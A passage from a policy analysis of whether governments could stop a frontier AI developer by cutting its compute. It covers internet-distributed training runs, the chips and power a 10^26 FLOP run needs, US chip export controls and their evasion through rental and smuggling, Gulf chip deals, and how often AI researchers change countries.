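In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used heavy compression to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), the largest such run documented by March 2026. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants could join or leave when they liked, and at least 70 contributed at some point. Software scored each contribution by whether it improved the model, and participants were paid for useful work.

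The participants exchanged changes every 30 batches, each sending only the 64 largest from every block of 4,096 numbers. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants added what they had left out to the next round, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run by the company Prime Intellect, reached about 82% with a model one-seventh the size.

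*Agora* (July 2026) described a 40-day training run called Pluralis-8B, which used mostly consumer graphics cards. These cards have too little memory to hold a whole large model, so each participant held only part of the model, and nobody had the complete weights.

The table compares the three runs with Grok 4, which Epoch estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The totals for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B come from a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

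| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 B200s at full participation | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The method works, but it produced a model about as good as one from 2023. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, no better than guessing at random among four answers.

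Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold. Epoch calculated in December 2025 that, if both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks bandwidth will not prevent this. Gathering enough chips is harder, because frontier developers can afford proper data centers and have little reason to join.

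Past projects suggest a wide range for how much computing power people might pool over the internet. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, so an internet training run of that size would probably need to pay its participants too.

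### How much computing one frontier model needs

Comparisons with Grok 4 may exaggerate how much compute a frontier model needs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to a proposal from OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training.

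The number of chips for such a run depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumes that large training runs reach 30% of that speed. At that rate, doing 10^26 operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 19,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly a thousandth of the world total in May, which Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated at about 20 million.

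OpenAI's site in Abilene uses about 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. With chips that efficient, the run needs about 16 MW of IT power. With older H100s, which use 1.4 kilowatts each, it needs 27 MW.

| Length of a 10^26 FLOP run | H100-equivalents | IT power with Abilene's chips (MW) | IT power with H100s (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 193,000 | 156 | 270 |
| 30 days | 64,000 | 52 | 90 |
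| 100 days | 19,000 | 16 | 27 |

A full gigawatt of the Abilene chips could in theory finish in a day and a half. In practice it would take longer, because keeping so many chips busy requires very large batches, and beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns.

These figures double if the developer uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast on these chips. They apply to most Claude models but perhaps not to the strongest. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Claude Mythos and Fable may well have used more compute. He takes 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large run. Even a run that large would need 234 MW for 100 days with the Abilene chips, or 468 MW in 16-bit arithmetic.

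So a gigawatt site is much larger than a developer needs for one training run of the size Kaplan describes. Colossus 1, with 276,000 H100-equivalents, could finish such a run in a week. Anthropic's smallest known site, a 42 MW one in New York, could finish it in 100 days. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could finish it in 24 days if its chips achieved the same 30%. A state that closed the world's largest data center could therefore delay the run only until the developer cleared space at another site and restarted from saved weights.

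The gap between internet training and these models is also smaller than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests. Covenant-72B used about 1/210 of 10^26 FLOP. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach 10^26 FLOP around the end of 2027, though the frontier will presumably have advanced by then. But Covenant's 160 chips were equal to only about 400 H100s. A 100-day run of that size would need nearly 50 times as many, and more to make up for the efficiency lost by spreading it out.

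Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast progress in algorithms. Some of this progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model that has finished its initial training on text tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had done better in the initial training.

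Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites. Most of the work is generating attempts, and the chips that do this can use weights a few updates old while they wait for new ones. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using attempts that more than 800 machines generated and sent over the internet. Those machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the weights, so about 80% of the computing could be done over slow connections.

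### What the rest of a developer's computing does

Final training runs are a small part of what a developer does, which is why Anthropic uses several sites with a combined capacity of gigawatts even if training one model takes only 16 MW for 100 days.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the best recent figures. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development, and estimated that less than a third served customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that its spending on computing and infrastructure rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. In all of 2023, it was $433 million.

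In the Carnegie model, 100 MW rents for nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, Anthropic's spending of $10 billion a quarter would pay for about 1.7 GW, and a 10^26 FLOP training run at 16 MW would use about 1% of that. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's contracts have different prices and its spending covers more than rent, but the run's share would be small even if the estimate were far off.

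The filing counts final training runs as research and development, so it does not separate them from experiments. Josh You told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that AI companies use a lot of their total computing to find out which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it pays for a long run. Some of the computing also goes into unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. A more detailed breakdown may become public, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things, including how they allocate computing.

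A developer therefore needs gigawatts of capacity, but not all in one place. Experiments are mostly separate jobs, so a developer can run each one wherever it has free chips. It can also serve customers from many sites.

If a government closes one large site, the developer can move its most important training run to another and make room by cutting back on experiments or customer use. The developer still loses income, and its research slows down. To stop the run itself, the government would need authority over nearly all of the developer's large sites. Neither Indiana nor Tennessee has that authority over Anthropic, but the federal government has authority over every US site that Epoch lists for the company.

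The threat to income can still be strong. A developer that has to replace 1.7 gigawatts abroad faces the same queues for power and equipment whether it builds one campus or twenty, although small sites are easier to connect. It would also have to obtain about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has.

### Data centers in orbit and at sea

Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of land and grid power by putting data centers at sea or in orbit. Microsoft tested the first idea from 2018 to 2020 by running 864 ordinary servers in a sealed container on the seabed near Orkney, in Scotland. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to train a very small language model. Google announced plans that month to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up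 to a million data center satellites. A 10^26 FLOP run would take one H100 more than 5,000 years, so Starcloud's test provides little evidence about whether anyone could train a frontier model in orbit.

A data center in orbit would still be under some state's authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and states must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. An American company's satellites would normally stay under American law.

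Jurisdiction at sea depends on the distance from land. The seabed near Orkney is in British territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, so Britain could have ordered Microsoft to switch off the servers there. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. A developer could register its ship in a country with light rules, but its home government could still give the company orders and refuse to let it export the chips.

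## Chip export controls: what happened when access was cut

A developer that wants to rebuild abroad needs advanced chips, and the US government has some control over where those chips go. Since October 2022, it has tried to keep the best ones from Chinese companies, which still have engineers, money and electricity. China is therefore the closest thing to an experiment in which capable developers lose access to one input and keep the rest.

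The export controls on China are a messy test of cutting off access because chips kept arriving by other routes and the US government changed the rules nearly every year. Chinese developers' experience is still good evidence of how much losing access hurts, but because they could not regain the chips by agreeing to a rule, it is weak evidence of whether the threat of losing access would make a developer comply. The chip agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia are more direct evidence about compliance, since the buyers accepted conditions.

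### Who can stop a chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon in Taiwan using machines from ASML. TSMC or a packaging firm then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that comes mostly from South Korea.

| Step | Main companies | Home government | How the US government reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Export licenses |
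| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Rules on foreign goods made with American technology |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Netherlands | The same rules, and agreement with the Dutch government |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | The same rules |

The *foreign direct product rule* lets the US government require a license for products made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this authority over foreign-made chips and equipment.

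The US government would rather have its allies restrict exports themselves. The Netherlands and Japan published their own equipment restrictions in 2023, and The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* describes how the US rules of that October aligned with them. A year later, the US government offered exemptions to countries that adopted matching controls, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

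Chip foundries also have to check their customers. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule is aimed at Chinese designers who might order from TSMC under another name, but any developer that designed its own chip to avoid depending on Nvidia would still need a foundry.

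### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They required licenses to export high-end chips, chip design software and chipmaking equipment to China, and in some cases BIS would refuse them by default, according to CSIS's *Export Control*. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that fell just outside the limits. A year after the first controls, BIS changed the limits and extended the license requirement to exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

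In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the rule would hurt data center hubs in middle-tier countries, such as Johor in Malaysia, and push some demand toward American cloud companies or back to the United States. These predictions were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

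US policy on chip sales to China shifted during 2025. In April, the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In November, it blocked the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In December, it allowed sales of the H200, which is older than Blackwell but much better than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized this change in January. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

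The largest recent change is a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Previously, the controls mostly depended on who owned the chips, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips by renting them from someone else. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop remote computing from getting around the limits on shipments. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

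"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would take seven years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments or a modest service without its provider needing a license, but not enough for a frontier run.

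| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | Banned |
| H200 chips to China | Licenses case by case, with a volume limit |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | License required |
| Chips for a foreign data center that rents more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies | License required |
| Chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | License required, unless the user's ultimate parent is American |
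| A Chinese company using chips in the United States from abroad | Legal |

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, addresses the last row. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it by early December, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, the Chip Security Act of 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to be able to verify their location. That would help against smuggling but not rental, since a rented chip in Johor is at the location listed in its export papers.

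Under the November rule, the exemption in the table's fifth row depends on where the developer's parent company has its headquarters. Moving the head office abroad is the cheapest way for an American developer to relocate, but the developer would then lose the exemption and need a license for every new cluster in those five countries.

The rule also took effect quickly, within four days of its release, and Commerce issued it without the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Advanced chips for a non-Chinese company in Britain or Canada need no such license today. BIS could in principle change that in a week, while the developer would need two or three years to build a data center there.

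### What China can make for itself

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to check. Huawei's Horinger site alone has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If that were Huawei's entire production for a year, the claim would require Nvidia to produce over 16 million H100-equivalents in 2027, nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Nvidia may produce that much, but the estimate is more useful as a sign that Huawei is very far behind than as an exact figure.

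*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck for Huawei's chips. A processor without enough of it spends much of its time waiting for data, so Huawei could improve its processors and still be unable to produce many more useful chips.

The controls may also have helped Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that they spurred China's chip industry. Huawei launched its Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the controls, but Chinese companies began deploying them widely only in 2024 and 2025. That timing fits the argument, but the worldwide rush to build AI data centers began at about the same time and would have raised demand for any working chip.

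In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Running a trained model for users, known as inference, is easier to move to a new kind of chip than a large training run, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek could train its best models without Nvidia chips.

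Legal imports have added little. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. China approved the import of more than 400,000 in January, as The Decoder reported. By November only about 40,000 had arrived, according to an estimate by Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

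Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. In the interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), the Asia bureau chief of The Information discussed why DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, now have more money than they can spend on computing. A binding control on one input should have this effect, leaving companies unable to buy computing they can afford.

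### Renting chips in Johor

Chinese companies could still rent chips, and many did so in Malaysia. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The main hub is the state of Johor, across the water from Singapore.

TechSpot summarizes a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, in data centers that non-Chinese companies own and run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Wall Street Journal described data centers from Johor to Senawang as a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. The Journal also reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth about $2.5 billion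 in Malaysia, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

A cluster of that size would equal about 90,000 H100s and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three weeks. But in March 2026, Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, 4% of the plan.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources. Together they make it fairly certain that large Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and likely that those developers train important models there. The reports are not enough to match a particular model to a particular building in Johor. Even the large Johor site on Epoch AI's June list has no named owner or user. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) points out that some of Malaysia's data centers also do ordinary work for social media and online shops.

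The American government can stop the owner of a data center in Johor from getting more chips, even though it cannot close the site. The November rule uses that power against data centers that already exist. One that was already providing significant computing to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or it will "face future export restrictions". The threat works because an AI data center needs new chips every few years. Losing suppliers would do much less harm to a chlorine plant with working tanks.

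Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Korean news report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The paper also relays reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had put loans on hold. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". All of this evidence is from those first weeks, and BIS may yet grant many licenses.

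Malaysia's government went along with the American policy. On November 24, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, along with six related firms. Malaysia told its data center operators not to host or serve any of the seven. It was already considering its own law to supervise data centers and high-end chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

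Malaysia stood to lose a lot of investment whether it sided with the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Over that period, American investors contributed about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors about 38 billion, which gave Malaysia good reason to side with Washington. Its data centers gave it little bargaining power because the American government controlled the supply of chips for them.

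Malaysian landlords and their lenders bore the immediate costs. ByteDance and Alibaba also lose capacity if the sites stop serving them. Moving to a third country would not exempt them from the data center rule, which covers exports to every country, but they can still legally use US-based chips from abroad.

### Smuggling

Estimates of how many chips reached China illegally vary widely, partly because they count different things.

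| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips through 2025 (median estimate) |
| Nanos and colleagues | More than 1.5 GW | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China |
| The Information, cited by Grunewald | About 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion | Shipments that one broker allegedly helped arrange |

If the 1.5 gigawatts refers to chips that draw as much power as H100s, it equals about 1.1 million chips. That is well above Epoch's figure, but it may include most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

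Trade statistics offer one way to check for smuggled AI servers. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the first country a server goes to, while China records the country that made it, so a server that passes through Malaysia or Indonesia counts as trade from Taiwan only in China's figures. Ordinary servers take this route legally, but the ones coming through those two countries had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The statistics can't separate smuggled servers from any that had a license.

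Individual cases are harder to settle. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Grunewald cites. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In another case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would need over 100 MW of power, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity.

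Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. If so, closing both routes would have cut that computing roughly in half. A government could more easily restrict chip supply to a developer at home, because an American company with auditors and shareholders would find smuggling much harder than a chain of small trading firms does, though it could still rent chips.

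### Why the models are closer than the chips

On December 3, 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That is a smaller gap than might be expected, given that China has a seventh of America's computing.

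Part of the explanation is that the two gaps have different units. When capability grows quickly, a large ratio in computing corresponds to a short delay. If developers use the same methods and one has k times as much computing for its best model, the other reaches the same level later by roughly

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth in effective computing, meaning the growth in computing itself times the improvement in algorithms. Epoch's figure for the growth of frontier training runs is about fivefold a year. Suppose better algorithms add another factor of three. Then g is 15, and a sevenfold disadvantage puts a developer about nine months behind. Without any progress in algorithms, the delay would be about 15 months.

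A country's total chip count also matters less than it seems to for training a single model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs a critical mass of chips, and that it has enough to match the largest American training runs. Anthropic's figures support this. China's 10% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is about 2 million, enough for a hundred simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. In practice, many companies share those chips, which vary in type and location. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if past growth continues. China's total would then start to limit what it could train, though Anthropic's recent models suggest that training runs are growing more slowly than that.

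Chinese developers have also had to use their chips economically. A company with few chips has more reason to work on efficient training, and it can learn from other companies' publications and models. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much difference distillation makes. But a developer that relies on it will tend to stay a little behind its source, which roughly matches the short, steady lag Raschka found.

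The three-month figure probably also understates the gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice as far as on the general index. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and American developers have stronger ones that they have not released. A developer with too few chips also has to limit its customers or run fewer experiments, and benchmarks don't capture either effect because they measure only how well a model answers.

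Chinese developers seem to have lost income, run fewer experiments and been delayed by several months when their access to chips was cut, but they remain among those able to build strong models. A delay of that size may be useful to a government worried about what the world's best model can do, but it is far from enough for one that wants to stop a particular developer from training a dangerous model. An American developer cut off today would probably do better than the Chinese ones for the first year or two, because it would start with far more chips, and worse after that if it had no alternative supplier like Huawei.

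### Chips for conditions in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted the same chips, and the US government was willing to allow the sales with conditions. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with both countries to build frontier AI data centers, according to Brookings. Both countries need US licenses for advanced chips.

The first conditions were about ownership and suppliers. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment and gave up Chinese investments, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. According to The Decoder, the United States feared that Chinese companies could use restricted hardware through third parties without the hardware entering China. In the 2025 agreement, the UAE also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, according to the White House.

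Later conditions concerned security. A 2024 program lets BIS approve a foreign data center in advance, so exporters do not need a license for each shipment. The program sets high standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be "safe and secure", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, provided that both met security and reporting requirements.

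None of the published conditions requires testing a model for dangerous capabilities or holding it back if it fails. In the 2024 program, "safe and secure" refers to keeping the technology from thieves and unauthorized users. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a model safety condition. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have given access to countries and companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But the rule's own control on models, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models, and BIS has now repealed it. The government does not publish individual licenses, so some could include safety conditions.

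The Gulf agreements show that buyers will accept demanding terms for chips. G42 changed its suppliers and investments, and the UAE agreed to invest in American sites. They accepted these terms because no other seller could offer comparable chips in such numbers. A requirement to test models would probably burden them less, so it seems very unlikely that they would have rejected the agreements over one.

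The U.S. government would have to want to tie chip access to safety testing, and so far it has used chips mainly to keep China out and to win investment. It would also need a different kind of inspector, because officials can count chips and check a building's locks without knowing anything about the models inside, but a testing requirement means somebody has to examine the models. The idea is not far-fetched, since some researchers have proposed making chip access depend on safety duties, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls directly to two of Anthropic's models.

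The US government cannot use export licenses to impose conditions on American developers that build at home. A company that buys chips from Nvidia and installs them in Texas exports nothing, so it needs no export license. The government can impose such conditions only when the developer tries to build abroad.

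## Researchers, capital and head offices: what records show about companies leaving

An American developer may need a license to send advanced chips abroad, but not to hire a researcher in London or take money from Abu Dhabi. If people and money move easily, a government that controls chips and data centers could still lose a company's research and head office. Career records, company filings and past threats to leave give some idea of how often this happens.

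### Researchers change employers more often than countries

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves by people in AI jobs from 2010 to 2022. It identifies AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions. The 10% of firms that hired the most received 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the leading firms kept changing. In the United States, about 73% of the firms at the center of the AI hiring network were still there a year later, compared with about 91% for other kinds of work.

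That study can't show whether people change countries, because it counted only moves between firms with head offices in the same region, wherever the employee worked. A researcher who left Google's London office for Meta in California would count as moving within the American market, and one who left Google for Mistral, a French developer, would not be counted.

Newer figures cover the frontier developers themselves. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In an earlier count by the venture capital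 firm SignalFire, reported by Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

Researchers seem to change countries much less often. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 authors of papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2% a year. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. The study records employers, so a Google researcher who moved to Singapore would presumably count as having stayed.

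A low average can hide important departures. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded the Kimi developer, Moonshot.

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 271 of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those 271, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned to China. This shows that a Chinese company can staff a strong laboratory mostly with people who have never worked abroad. It doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, because a sample drawn from DeepSeek's papers consists largely of people who chose to work in China.

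Nearly 70% of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2025 who had taken their first degree in China still worked there, more than double the share in 2019, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. About 37% of the world's top researchers are now in China. An American developer looking to relocate could make little use of these researchers, since export controls would keep it from taking its best chips there.

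The United States still gains slightly more AI researchers than it loses. According to Stanford HAI's summary of its 2026 report, the number of AI scholars moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017. The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so the fall could come from fewer arrivals, more departures or both. The chart's figures, also from Zeki, are 324.6 at the peak in 2022 and 26 in 2025. These are twelve-month averages, apparently of monthly counts, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025. On the same assumption, Britain gained 62 people in 2025 and the United Arab Emirates 31. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so even a net loss of a few hundred a year would reduce that number very slowly. The data leave out China.

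### San Francisco and London

The San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C. together have 37% of American tech workers with AI skills, according to *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* by the property firm CBRE. The count is based on LinkedIn profiles and includes many people who apply AI at banks or consultancies and have never trained a model. The number of tech workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada rose 45% in a year to 751,000, probably in part because people added AI to their profiles.

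AI companies are much more geographically concentrated than AI workers. In *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, Gil (2026) calculates that Bay Area companies account for about 91% of the value of the world's private generative AI companies worth at least $1 billion. Gil is an investor in the area. A few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, account for much of the total. CBRE reports that the Bay Area has received 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020.

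A research cluster can outlast a change of owner, as London's did. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept the laboratory in London, where its researchers were. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Three years later its share was down to 18.6%, but Mistral and Anthropic, which gained the most, also hire in that region. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years, founded a company in London and raised $1.1 billion for it.

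When companies cluster in one city, employees can easily change jobs without moving house. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff of a San Francisco developer can leave for one almost at once. In Britain, DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to such agreements for six to twelve months. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, to Microsoft, and few of them would have had to leave San Francisco.

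If a developer moved its research abroad, its competitors in San Francisco could make offers to everyone who wanted to stay. The resulting loss of researchers belongs in R in the inequality. Nobody has measured this loss, because no frontier developer has asked most of its researchers to emigrate. There is strong evidence that researchers cluster and moderately good evidence that few change countries, but it doesn't show how many would refuse to follow their employer.

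### Visas and foreign offices

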